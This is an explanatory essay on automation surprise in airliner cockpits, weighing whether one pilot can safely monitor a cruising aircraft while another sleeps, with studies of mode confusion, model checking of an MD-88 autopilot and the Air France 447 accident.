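# Automation surprise and the sleeping pilot: can an automated flight be left without a human monitor?

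## Who watches an automated airliner in cruise

A large airliner spends most of a long flight in cruise, the level stretch between climb and descent. Computers fly it for nearly all of that time while two pilots supervise. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot supervise alone for a few hours while the other sleeps. Suppose an airliner is crossing an ocean at night on autopilot when something unexpected happens, and the pilot who could deal with it is asleep. Whether anyone may leave an aircraft in that state depends on what the automation does next, who notices, and how long it takes for a capable person to take control.

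In an automation surprise, the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. This happens even to pilots who are awake and watching their instruments. How much worse the problem gets when a pilot is asleep depends on how much of the flying the automation does.

### What the automation does, and what it leaves to the pilots

Four systems handle the routine work of cruise. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold an altitude, a heading or a stored route. Autothrust (autothrottle on a Boeing) adjusts engine power to hold a speed. Both usually take their targets from the flight management system (FMS), a computer that the pilots load before departure with the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds. The FMS uses these to calculate the track to steer and the expected time and fuel at each point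 ahead. The warning system displays the state of the engines, fuel, electrics, hydraulics and cabin pressure, and sounds an alert when something goes out of limits. On many aircraft types it also lists the actions to take, most of which a pilot still has to carry out.

In *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021) cite an average of no more than ten minutes of manual flying per airline flight.

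But all this equipment works towards targets that somebody has entered. If a pilot enters the wrong altitude, the autopilot will generally fly to it. The equipment can also disconnect or malfunction. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a Dutch-German study for the European regulator, examined what could go wrong with one pilot on duty and the autopilot always engaged. In that situation, an unwanted change of airspeed means that the autopilot has disconnected, been set wrongly or malfunctioned, or some combination of these. The pilot must respond to a change of airspeed at once, but usually has more time to diagnose a drift off heading or altitude.

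*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists six kinds of work that authorities consider when they assess the minimum crew of a large aeroplane: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. In cruise the automation does much of the first three, and the pilots monitor it. They also talk to air traffic controllers by voice or text link, to the airline's dispatchers, and to the cabin crew. They decide what to do if a thunderstorm is on the route or a state closes its airspace without warning. If a passenger falls gravely ill, someone has to choose an airport, check its weather and load a new arrival into the FMS.

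Two pilots share this work. The pilot flying is responsible for the flight path, while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, and usually handles the radio. Each cross-checks the other's actions and decisions to catch errors before they do harm. In one of the simulator experiments that Rutten and colleagues drew on, a pilot alone on duty had to deal with a medical emergency in the cabin and at first selected the wrong diversion airport. The crew found and corrected the error only after the resting pilot returned to the cockpit. A single case can't establish an error rate, and full crews make such mistakes too, but this one illustrates how a second pilot can help catch an error. Self-checking is a weak substitute because whatever misled the pilot the first time may do so again.

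Most of the time, the lone pilot's problem is having too little to do. In a separate simulator study, pilots who flew the cruise alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower and reported boredom throughout.

### From five crew members to two

Cockpits used to hold more people because people did more of this work by hand. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) lists five crew members in a 1950s commercial aircraft: a pilot, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Long-haul crews could be larger. A former employee of BOAC, then Britain's long-haul airline, recalls in a memoir for the pilots' union BALPA that the DC-7 also carried a relief first officer.

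Better voice radio removed the need for a radio operator. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) describes how radio beacons replaced the navigator over land, and how inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own measured movements, later did so over oceans. That left two pilots and a flight engineer. In the late 1970s, microprocessors made on-board systems small and reliable enough for Boeing to design the 757 and 767 for two pilots, with equipment monitoring the engines and systems in place of the flight engineer. Boeing had first planned the 767 for a crew of three, and Xu and colleagues recount how it persuaded the American regulator to accept two. An Airbus training executive cited by Werfelman (2018) says crews shrank from five to three in the 1960s and lost the flight engineer two decades later.

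The same executive regards one pilot as probably the "next logical step". That is a fair description of the trend, but removing the second pilot is a different kind of step. Radio operators, navigators and flight engineers were specialists whose work was taken over by equipment. The second pilot has the same skills as the first, and is there partly to catch the first pilot's mistakes and partly to take over if the first pilot collapses. Rauffet points out that authorities certify present cockpits so that the remaining crew can fly the aircraft if one pilot can no longer do the job. With a single pilot there would be no remaining crew, so the aircraft would have to be capable of flying entirely by itself, with support from the ground.

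Rutten and colleagues' report on single-pilot flying cites American data for 1980 to 1989 that give some idea of the value of a second pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and each time the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The comparison somewhat favours the two-pilot crew, because the charter aircraft of the 1980s lacked the emergency systems now fitted to some small aeroplanes, which can choose an airport and land without a pilot. The figures measure the value of a second pilot when the automation cannot finish the flight.

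European law still requires two pilots on commercial air transport flights in any turbojet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

### Four ways of crewing a long flight

Pilots already sleep on duty days, and three of the four arrangements below involve planned or permitted rest in flight. People who argue about crew size often conflate the four.

Airlines now fly their longest routes with an **augmented crew**, which has more pilots than the aircraft needs. With three or four pilots aboard, each can leave the cockpit to sleep while another qualified pilot takes the seat, so two remain on duty.

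**Controlled rest** is a short nap in the cockpit seat while the other pilot flies. European guidance limits it to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery and then a briefing. The pilot who slept should not take control during the recovery period because of sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Parallel British guidance for non-commercial flights, the CAA's *GM1 NCC.GEN.106(d) Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, explains that the 45-minute limit should keep actual sleep to about 30 minutes and so avoid deep sleep. Only one pilot rests at a time, strapped in, and the other must be fully able to control the aircraft throughout. The pilot on duty should postpone any action on the aircraft's systems that would normally need a cross-check. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots, a British professional body, treats such naps as a remedy for unforeseen fatigue, to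 be used at the commander's discretion.

**Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO)** would make the lone watch a planned part of the flight, with two pilots flying a long route that now takes more. For segments of 120 to 150 minutes in cruise, one pilot (the pilot flying) would be alone on duty while the other (the pilot resting) slept. Rutten and colleagues describe the procedure as manufacturers explained it to them. A segment may begin only if the automatic flight control system is engaged, there is no failure that would force an early end, and no trouble with weather or airspace is foreseeable. The two pilots first review the aircraft's status, the flight ahead, the procedures for abnormal events, and the state they expect at the end of the segment. If the work then becomes too much for one person, the pilot flying aborts the segment and calls the other, who needs time to wake up properly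 and a briefing before going on duty.

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has found that nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots on present cockpit designs. But the idea has not been dropped, and in December 2026 unions from across aviation joined the pilots' campaign against it (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

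**Single-pilot operations (SiPO)** would put one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing. Several versions have been proposed. The first extends the rules for small aircraft to large ones, which Rutten and colleagues dismiss because authorities accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft. In the second, a trained back-up, such as a flight attendant or a commuting pilot, travels aboard. In the third, automation replaces the second pilot. In the fourth, an operator on the ground supervises several flights and gives one of them full attention when it needs help. Rutten and colleagues consider it unrealistic to dedicate a ground operator to a single flight, because that would save no staff.

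eMCO's defenders can point out that controlled rest already leaves one pilot awake beside a sleeping colleague, and Rutten and colleagues accept the likeness when it comes to waking that colleague early. I̶t̶ The likeness has limits. A pilot can postpone anything that needs a cross-check for 45 minutes, or for 65 with the recovery period. Postponing it for two and a half hours is much harder, because weather, controllers and passengers will not wait that long. The nap is also an exception to meet unexpected tiredness, whereas eMCO would make the lone watch a routine part of the roster, and one segment could follow another with the pilots' roles exchanged.

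### When no human is monitoring

An aircraft is unmonitored only when no pilot who is awake and fit is supervising it, so a lone pilot can still be a monitor. The four arrangements differ in how many people have to fail before the aircraft is unmonitored.

| Arrangement | Pilots aboard | Pilots on watch in cruise | What leaves the aircraft unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented crew | Three or more | Two | Both pilots on watch fall asleep or become incapacitated |
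| Controlled rest | Usually two | One, for up to 45 minutes plus 20 of recovery | The one pilot on watch falls asleep or becomes incapacitated |
| eMCO | Two | One, for up to about 150 minutes plus recovery | The one pilot on watch falls asleep or becomes incapacitated |
| SiPO | One | One, for the whole flight | The only pilot sleeps or becomes incapacitated |

Under eMCO, then, if no one is monitoring the aircraft, the plan has failed. A pilot who has dozed off does not call for help, and the colleague who could notice is asleep as planned. An alarm that wakes one of them does not immediately restore supervision, because someone who has just woken is not yet fit to supervise. Both pilots may therefore be awake while neither can competently monitor the aircraft.

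A pilot alone on watch for two and a half hours may also need the lavatory. Airbus listed a safe lavatory break among its design aims for eMCO in a 2022 presentation cited by Rutten and colleagues, but manufacturers have not explained how they would achieve it. If the pilot leaves the cockpit while the other is still asleep, nobody is at the controls for some minutes.

With only one pilot aboard, every sleep is an unmonitored interval, planned or not. No version of SiPO in the report by Rutten and colleagues provides for planned sleep, and the report lists sleep as a cause of incapacitation, alongside acute illness and drug intoxication. Planned sleep also fits poorly with the research that Xu and colleagues reviewed, which recommends keeping single-pilot airliners to short routes because a pilot alone in the cockpit tires and loses alertness. They also leave open who would be in command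 if the captain left the cockpit, and whether support staff on the ground could take over the captain's duties. Planned sleep by a sole pilot is therefore a hypothetical case, but a useful one, because an aircraft fit for it would also be fit for a flight on which an eMCO pilot falls asleep unintentionally.

A ground operator would only partly fill the gap. An operator who supervises several flights and joins one when it needs help does not watch each one continuously, and cannot help an aircraft whose data link has failed. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a single-pilot airliner must in practice be able to fly autonomously, including choosing an aerodrome and landing.

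An evaluator of such an operation must first find out where its automation is likely to surprise people. The evaluator must then make sure that something detects when no one is able to monitor the flight and wakes a pilot, and that this pilot can take control with a correct picture of the flight. Detection, waking and takeover all take time, so the evaluator must also decide what the aircraft should do by itself in the meantime and test whether it can be trusted to do it.

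## How automation surprises pilots, and how to look for it beforehand

### What counts as an automation surprise

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) counts both unexpected actions and unexpected inaction by the automation as automation surprises. This definition comes from the authors' earlier work with Charles Billings, and later surveys of pilots have used similar ones.

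An automation surprise starts with a gap between what the pilots think the automation will do and what its settings will make it do. Someone may have pressed the wrong button, or the system may have switched settings by itself. The flight still looks normal at first. Woods and Sarter found that pilots usually discover the gap when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, or past the point where it should have started down, rather than from their displays. By then they may not have time to recover.

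Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected an example from pilots of the Boeing 737-300. A crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the FMS. They were using vertical navigation (VNAV), in which the FMS flies a stored climb and descent profile. The aircraft stayed level when it reached the displayed start of its descent, although the autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV were all engaged. By the time the pilots had worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the FMS descended at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

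The outdated entry did no harm until the descent was due, so on a long flight it could have stayed in the computer for hours. Under eMCO, the pilot who overlooked such an entry might be in bed when it took effect.

Automation surprise overlaps with several other problems, including mode confusion. A **mode** is one of the distinct states of an automated system, and the same input can have different results in different modes. **Mode confusion** means believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. It causes many automation surprises but not all of them. The crew at 29,000 feet, for example, knew that they were in VNAV but had overlooked a number.

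In a malfunction, by contrast, equipment stops doing what its designers intended. The 737's FMS was working as designed when it held the aircraft level, so no one would have predicted the event from reliability figures. A malfunction can also trigger a surprise, as faulty sensor data did on Air France 447, on Qantas 72 and in the two 737 MAX crashes.

Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud bang, whereas surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. A bang can startle a pilot who knew it was coming, and an aircraft that quietly fails to descend can surprise a pilot without startling them. A pilot woken by an alarm could well experience both, first startle at the noise and then surprise at the state of the aircraft. Field, Boland and colleagues (2018), in *Startle Effect Management*, warn that both can harm a pilot's performance in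 many ways. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (2017) recommends training pilots to observe their own thinking, so that they do not respond automatically and wrongly. Such training helps once an unexpected event has begun, but it doesn't help an evaluator predict where the automation will cause one.

### A climb that did not stop

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) analyses a case that shows how quickly automation can depart from what pilots expect. In the NASA study that the case comes from, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after abandoning an approach, and a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet.

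In vertical speed mode, the autopilot makes the aircraft climb at a rate the pilot sets. In airspeed mode, the aircraft climbs at whatever rate maintains the selected speed. Neither mode limits how high the aircraft climbs, so the pilot also arms altitude capture, which tells the autopilot to stop the climb at the selected altitude. Close to that altitude, the autopilot automatically enters another mode to level the aircraft off, and at the same moment it disarms altitude capture.

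| Moment | What the captain did | What the autopilot did | What the cockpit showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the climb | Set 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | Climbed in vertical speed mode | Altitude capture armed |
| Passing 4,000 feet | Pressed the airspeed button | Changed to airspeed mode | Altitude capture still armed |
| Three seconds later | Nothing | Entered the levelling-off mode and disarmed capture | The "armed" window went blank and another window showed the new mode |
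| A tenth of a second later | Turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute | Left the levelling-off mode and climbed in vertical speed mode | The "armed" window stayed blank |
| Passing 5,000 feet | Pressed altitude hold and switched off the autothrottle | Levelled off at about 5,500 feet | A voice warning sounded repeatedly |

The captain expected the wheel to change the rate of climb and leave the 5,000-foot limit in place, as it would have done four seconds earlier. Nobody can read a display in a tenth of a second, so more careful monitoring would not have prevented this error, though it might have revealed it before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

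As the aircraft passed its target altitude, the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." This was also wrong, because capture had armed normally and then disarmed. The captain noticed the surprise and corrected the altitude but still misunderstood the cause.

### How the gap opens

In that climb the autopilot entered the levelling-off mode without a command from the captain. Automation routinely changes modes this way, both when it reaches a target and to protect the aircraft. In Sarter and Woods's survey of 737-300 pilots, 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the pilot had asked for a climb or descent too steep for the aircraft to hold its speed. The autopilot then dropped the selected rate and changed to a mode that protected the speed, so the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically without anyone touching the controls.

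The effect of the captain's turn of the wheel also changed from one moment to the next. The same is true of pulling back the throttles at the start of take-off on the 737-300, where the autothrottle pushes the levers forward to take-off power. If the pilot pulls them back below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. From 64 knots onwards, they stay back. Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, and 16 described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected. Three of those remembered the missing step when asked about it directly. Of the four who included the step unprompted, one thought it was merely standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

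Settings on one panel can also override settings on another. On the same aircraft, the pilot must select a lower altitude on the panel below the windscreen before the FMS can begin the stored descent. If the pilot forgets, the aircraft stays at cruise altitude and slows down, even though the descent in the FMS is correct.

Feedback about all this is usually present but easy to miss. The mode display shows short letter codes at the top of the main flight instrument, and in the MD-88 the decisive clue was a code that disappeared. To predict what the aircraft will do next, a pilot may have to combine that display with the map, the selected altitude and several pages of the FMS. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* cites an eye-tracking study in which crews typically spent less than 5% of their viewing time on the mode display. When Sarter and Woods switched off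 the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the instrument where the indication had disappeared.

Pilots use a **mental model**, a working idea of how the system behaves, to fill in what the displays leave out. These models have gaps. For example, some pilots changed the cruise speed in the FMS and assumed that the new speed would carry over to the descent. It did not, and the aircraft accelerated at the start of the descent when they expected it to slow down. Line flying often fails to close such gaps because pilots learn a few reliable methods and avoid the rest. This is sensible, but it leaves them poorly prepared when an unusual clearance or a partial failure forces them out of their routine.

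The last mechanism is harder to spot because the automation copes well for a while. Suppose the pilots have selected VNAV for a descent, and an unforecast tailwind carries the aircraft faster than planned. On a Boeing, according to the Brazilian analysis, the FMS tries to stay on the descent path and lets the aircraft accelerate. Depending on the altitude, it may allow a speed 15 knots above target, or one up to 11 knots short of the aircraft's maximum. It also allows the aircraft to be up to 150 feet above the path. If it can't stay within 150 feet without more speed, it changes from path mode to speed mode and abandons the path. The mode display changes from VNAV PTH to VNAV SPD, and a message appears on the FMS screen that more drag is needed. By then the speed and height margins are used up, and unless the pilots intervene, the aircraft will miss the crossing altitudes they selected VNAV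 to meet.

Woods and Sarter found that the risk of surprise is greatest when automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users' mental models of it have gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Sleep worsens all three conditions. During a rest, the automation acts without instructions from the sleeping pilot, who receives no feedback and wakes with knowledge of the flight that may be two hours out of date.

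### What pilots can predict and explain

Sarter and Woods studied 737-300 pilots using three methods, so that each could check the others. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies describing particular surprises. They then watched ten crews training for the aircraft over 15 simulator sessions. These pilots soon learned the standard procedures, but in the last sessions many still could not apply what they knew to an unusual situation such as an abandoned take-off.

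For the third study, they built the reported problems into an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Of the 20 pilots, 14 had line experience on the type, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any routine task, such as changing the route. More than 14 fell short on tasks that required them to predict mode changes or understand how the system worked. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals. Line experience made a major difference on only three tasks.

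The same two researchers later studied the Airbus A320, whose automation had more autonomy and authority, and its pilots also reported surprises, so the problem was not limited to an early generation of equipment.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe (2017), in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested understanding on a larger scale by asking 202 airline pilots to explain in writing why properly working automation had done something unexpected. Each pilot received three of five events to explain, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable.

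| What the aircraft did | The reason | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the line to the runway | It met the beam too fast or at too sharp an angle for the autopilot's permitted turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | The autopilot had entered its altitude capture mode and no longer responded to the new setting | 49% |
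| Did not turn after take-off | The autopilot held the runway track until a certain altitude | 48% |
| Did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | The change had left a break in the stored route, and the FMS kept the last heading | 29% |
| Missed the required altitudes during a VNAV descent | The FMS's hidden calculations depended on the aircraft's position, speed and energy | 21% |

The range is often given as 19% to 86%, as in the paper's abstract, but those figures match the numbers of pilots in its results, not the percentages.

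Pilots best understood the event they would recognise from flying by hand, since anyone who approaches the beam too fast will overshoot it. They least understood the two events that depend on calculations inside the FMS that no pilot can see. Rank, years of flying, flight hours and source of training did not predict who would give good explanations. Yet only eight pilots rated their own knowledge of automation as small or very small.

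A written test has limits. Some of the events could not occur on the aircraft a given pilot was flying, and a pilot who can't explain why an aircraft isn't descending may still be able to make it descend. But a pilot's explanation affects what he or she expects next time. The MD-88 captain who thought that capture had never armed would have expected capture to work the next time it was armed.

### How often surprises happen, and who notices

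Automation surprises are common and usually harmless. De Boer and Hurts questioned 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. Nine in ten surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and one led to damage. In Brazil, 145 pilots answered a similar questionnaire in June 2021 and reported an average of two mode confusions a year, with a third reporting none. One would expect the Brazilian figure to be lower, because mode confusion is only one source of surprise.

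The Brazilian pilots with the most flight hours reported the fewest confusions. Of these pilots, 53% said they had had none in the past year, compared with 12% of the least experienced. This is somewhat at odds with the finding that experience did not improve pilots' explanations. Perhaps experienced pilots have learned to avoid the troublesome modes without learning how they work, or no longer think small surprises are worth reporting. Avoiding those modes would work well in routine flying, but much less well when pilots could not choose the mode.

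The same survey contains the most encouraging evidence for leaving the cruise to one pilot. When asked which phase of flight was most prone to mode confusion, 36% of pilots chose the approach, 23% the abandoned landing, 22% the descent and none the cruise. Cruise may still produce surprises, since each pilot could name only the worst phase, but the result agrees with the reports from the 737-300, most of which involved changes of altitude, speed or route. A diversion or an emergency descent would end this advantage by putting the aircraft into one of the more confusing phases while the second pilot was asleep.

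Pilots noticed most of these events themselves, which matters even more for a flight without a monitor. Of the Dutch pilots, 89% had noticed their latest surprise themselves, while an alerting system had revealed 7% and the other pilot 5%. In Brazil, the pilots noticed 81% themselves, their colleagues noticed 17%, and alerts revealed 1%. Air traffic control caught almost none in either country.

So people caught more than nine in ten surprises. If one pilot goes to bed, no colleague is there to catch what the other misses, and if the other then dozes off, only the alerts remain. Alerts would probably catch more than the 1% or 7% they caught in these surveys, because a pilot often noticed the surprise before an alert was due. But the surveys could not count surprises that nobody noticed. An operator who wants to rely on alerts would therefore have to show that one would sound in time for each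 surprise.

### Inattention or an opaque system?

Researchers disagree about why automation surprises pilots. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses the Dutch survey to compare two explanations.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey emphasized attention. They argued that when automation nearly always works, people trust it too much and check it less, until they lose track of what it is doing. Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field instead described surprise as a normal part of making sense of a complicated situation. Pilots fit what they see into their current understanding, and revise that understanding when the mismatch becomes too large. On this view, even a conscientious pilot can be surprised, because the system gives too few clues to what it is doing.

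De Boer and Dekker derived three tests from these accounts. If excessive trust is the cause, trust should fall sharply after a surprise, an alert or a colleague should usually reveal the mismatch, and pilots should blame overtrust or poor awareness of the situation. If the cause is an opaque system, trust may survive, pilots will often notice the mismatch themselves, and they should blame a lack of knowledge about the system.

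Each result appears to favour an opaque system, rather than overtrust or poor awareness, as the explanation for automation surprise. After their latest surprise, 59% of 180 pilots reported no change in trust, and only 9% reported a reduction in the upper half of the scale. The great majority had noticed the surprise themselves. Of the 315 reasons pilots mentioned, 38 were overtrust and 25 were poor awareness.

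These results are weaker than they look. The pilots' trust could have stayed the same because it was already calibrated, meaning that it matched the automation's real reliability and allowed for an occasional surprise. People are also unreliable at reporting their own inattention, and De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may prefer to remember having solved the problem themselves.

The evidence on causes is the most doubtful. Pilots most often blamed a system malfunction, which they cited for 63% of the events. De Boer and Dekker count this as support for the view that the system is opaque, reasoning that certified equipment rarely fails and that the pilots had probably misunderstood it. Their interpretation is plausible, but the pilots did not say this themselves. The percentage for overtrust also depends on the denominator, since its 38 mentions are 12% of all reasons but 21% of all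 events. The figure for lack of knowledge is 19%. If that is a share of events, as the 63% must be, pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

The simulator study provides better evidence that inattention doesn't fully explain automation surprise. Sarter and Woods questioned pilots directly in quiet moments of the flight, and most still could not predict what the automation would do. Watching the instruments more closely would not have given them that knowledge. But the pilots who overlooked the lost guidance signal had a problem with attention, or at least with noticing what was in front of them. Each explanation fits some cases, and Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still presented them as rival directions for prevention.

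Woods and Sarter had earlier objected to the habit of blaming either the pilot or the machine. They heard designers respond to reports of trouble by saying that the system had "performed as designed" or that the pilots had behaved erratically. They thought the pilot and the machine had failed to coordinate, and that a remedy had to address both.

An alert pilot with a faulty mental model of the automation will still misread it, and in an eMCO cockpit the lone pilot has no colleague awake whose model might be better. A device that keeps the pilot alert is therefore not enough. Operators need to look for automation surprises as well as drowsiness.

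### Looking for surprises before the flight

**Incident reports** show what has gone wrong in real operations, where pilots face distractions that a laboratory leaves out. The Brazilian analysis cites a review of 300 reports to an American safety programme, of which 184 involved problems with recognising or understanding modes. About 63% of the classified reports concerned the vertical path together with speed, so an evaluator can begin there.

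But pilots write reports voluntarily, and Sarter and Woods point out that the reports analysed before their survey covered only incidents serious enough to threaten safety. Reports also arrive after an aircraft has entered service, so no airline has any for a way of flying that it has never used. A pilot who slept through a surprise that corrected itself would have nothing to report.

**Simulator trials** can test a new cockpit with real pilots before anyone relies on it. The trials on the 737-300 worked well because Sarter and Woods placed known difficulties at points in the flight where a pilot would have to deal with them, instead of just asking for a realistic flight and waiting for trouble.

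Even so, a trial covers only the sequences that its designers thought of or that happen to occur. The MD-88 surprise depended on the captain turning a wheel a tenth of a second after an automatic mode change. On another day, the same captain might have turned it a few seconds earlier, and the surprise would not have occurred.

**Model checking** deals with this problem by using a computer to try all the sequences. The analyst describes the automation as a state machine, which lists its possible states and the events that move it from one to another. A second state machine represents a pilot's plausible mental model. The program then checks every reachable combination of their states and reports any in which the two disagree.

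Rushby did this for the MD-88 autopilot. He left out speeds, altitudes and climb rates and kept only the modes. In his mental model, altitude capture stays on from the moment the pilot arms it until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot cancels it. The real autopilot will level off if capture is armed or if it has already entered the levelling-off mode. The two agree as long as this condition holds:

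*pilot expects capture = (capture is armed) or (mode is levelling-off)*

The program looked for any sequence of events that would make one side true and the other false. It found one with three steps:

1. The pilot arms capture. Both sides are true.
2. The aircraft nears the altitude. The autopilot disarms capture and enters the levelling-off mode, so both sides remain true.
3. The pilot selects vertical speed. The autopilot leaves the levelling-off mode with capture disarmed. The right side is now false, while the pilot still expects the aircraft to level off.

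This is the surprise that caught the captain. The search took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

Rushby then tried a repair that Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had proposed after examining the same case by hand, which kept capture armed until the aircraft reached the altitude. The program found a new mismatch. If the pilot chose to hold the present altitude during the climb, the repaired autopilot would cancel capture, but the pilot would expect it to stay on. Rushby reversed that part of the repair, and the program then found that pressing the capture button a second time during the levelling-off would disarm capture while the aircraft continued to level off. After he made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, the program went through all seven remaining states and found no disagreement. Each repair had looked reasonable, and finding its flaw in a simulator might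 have taken many flights.

One of his further experiments is directly relevant to a pilot who has been asleep. To represent somebody who misremembers the setting, he added a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about capture at any moment. The program immediately found many mismatches. He then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the modelled pilot read it before every action. After that, no action by the forgetful pilot led to a surprise.

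A good display can make up for what a pilot has forgotten if the pilot looks at it before touching anything. The model included this habit as an assumption. Eye-tracking results give reason to doubt it even in fully awake pilots, and an evaluator would have to test it separately in people who have just woken up.

Model checking has other limits. It can only compare the automation with a mental model that somebody has written down, and real pilots may hold a different one. Analysts can derive a model from the training manual, which at least reveals where the manual is misleading. The description of the machine may also be wrong, and Rushby did not claim that his matched the real MD-88 autopilot. His method leaves out limits on attention and the difficulty of recalling the right mental model under pressure. A clean result therefore means only that the program found no conflict between two simplified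 descriptions. It does not prove that the aircraft will not surprise anyone.

Quantities that change continuously are also difficult to check. The VNAV descent in a tailwind depends on wind, speed and a 150-foot margin, and a program that tracked every possible value could have too many states to search. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* examines Tarom flight 381, on which an older version of Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised the crew. That system was difficult to analyze with model checking alone, so the study combined it with a simulation of how the pilots and the aircraft behaved over time.

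The methods work best in sequence. Incident reports suggest which functions to examine, model checking finds the combinations that could mislead a pilot, and simulator trials show whether those combinations mislead real pilots and how long the pilots take to recover. For eMCO, the trials would need to test pilots who had slept through part of the flight, because those in the 737 and MD-88 simulators had followed it from the start. A suitable test would leave an outdated cruise altitude in the FMS before one pilot went to bed, wake that pilot near the start of the descent, and measure how long it took to find the error.

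## Accidents in which automation surprised the crew

Most automation surprises end with the pilot confused and the altitude corrected, but on four flights between 2008 and 2019 they ended in serious injuries or the death of everyone aboard. Two of the four aircraft were in cruise, which none of the Brazilian pilots had picked as the phase most prone to mode confusion. On both aircraft, a pilot had left the cockpit to rest less than ten minutes earlier.

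### Air France 447: a captain called back from his rest

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard, including an augmented crew of a captain and two co-pilots. Search teams raised the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months after the crash. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators (BEA), uses their data to follow the flight second by second.

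An A330 measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. As the aircraft crossed an area of tropical storms, ice crystals probably blocked the probes for a short time. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected, as their designers intended. The flight controls also changed from normal law to a version of alternate law in which the computers no longer prevented the pilot from stalling the aircraft.

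An aircraft stalls when its **angle of attack**, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too steep and the wing loses lift. This can happen with the engines working normally. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| About 02:02 | Cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot | The captain left the cockpit to rest |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, and the controls changed to alternate law | The co-pilot flying took over by hand and pulled the nose up |
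| 02:10:16 | The aircraft was climbing with false speed readings | The other co-pilot said, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 02:10:36 | The left speed display became correct again, about 50 knots slower than before | The pilot flying had agreed to descend but kept climbing |
| 02:10:50 | The aircraft was near 37,500 feet | The other co-pilot began calling the captain |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously | The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again |
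| About 02:11:42 | The aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain came back |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft struck the sea | |

The co-pilots heard the autopilot disconnect and took over at once, but they did not know why it had disconnected. The flight control computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no message on the cockpit's central warning screen showed this. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change of control law, and the messages replaced one another quickly. One of them gave a maximum speed but no minimum. BEA thinks this may have helped persuade the pilot flying that the aircraft was going too fast. About a minute into the stall, he said he had the impression that they were going fast, moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

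A second surprise came from the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show the pilot where to steer. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then returned several times in different modes. Just before the continuous stall warning, they reappeared in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change. The pilot flying seems to have followed the bars, which indicated that the nose should be raised when the stall warning required lowering it.

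#### Why the captain's return did not help

The captain returned within a minute of being called, 2 minutes and 46 seconds before impact. He had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he never identified the stall either.

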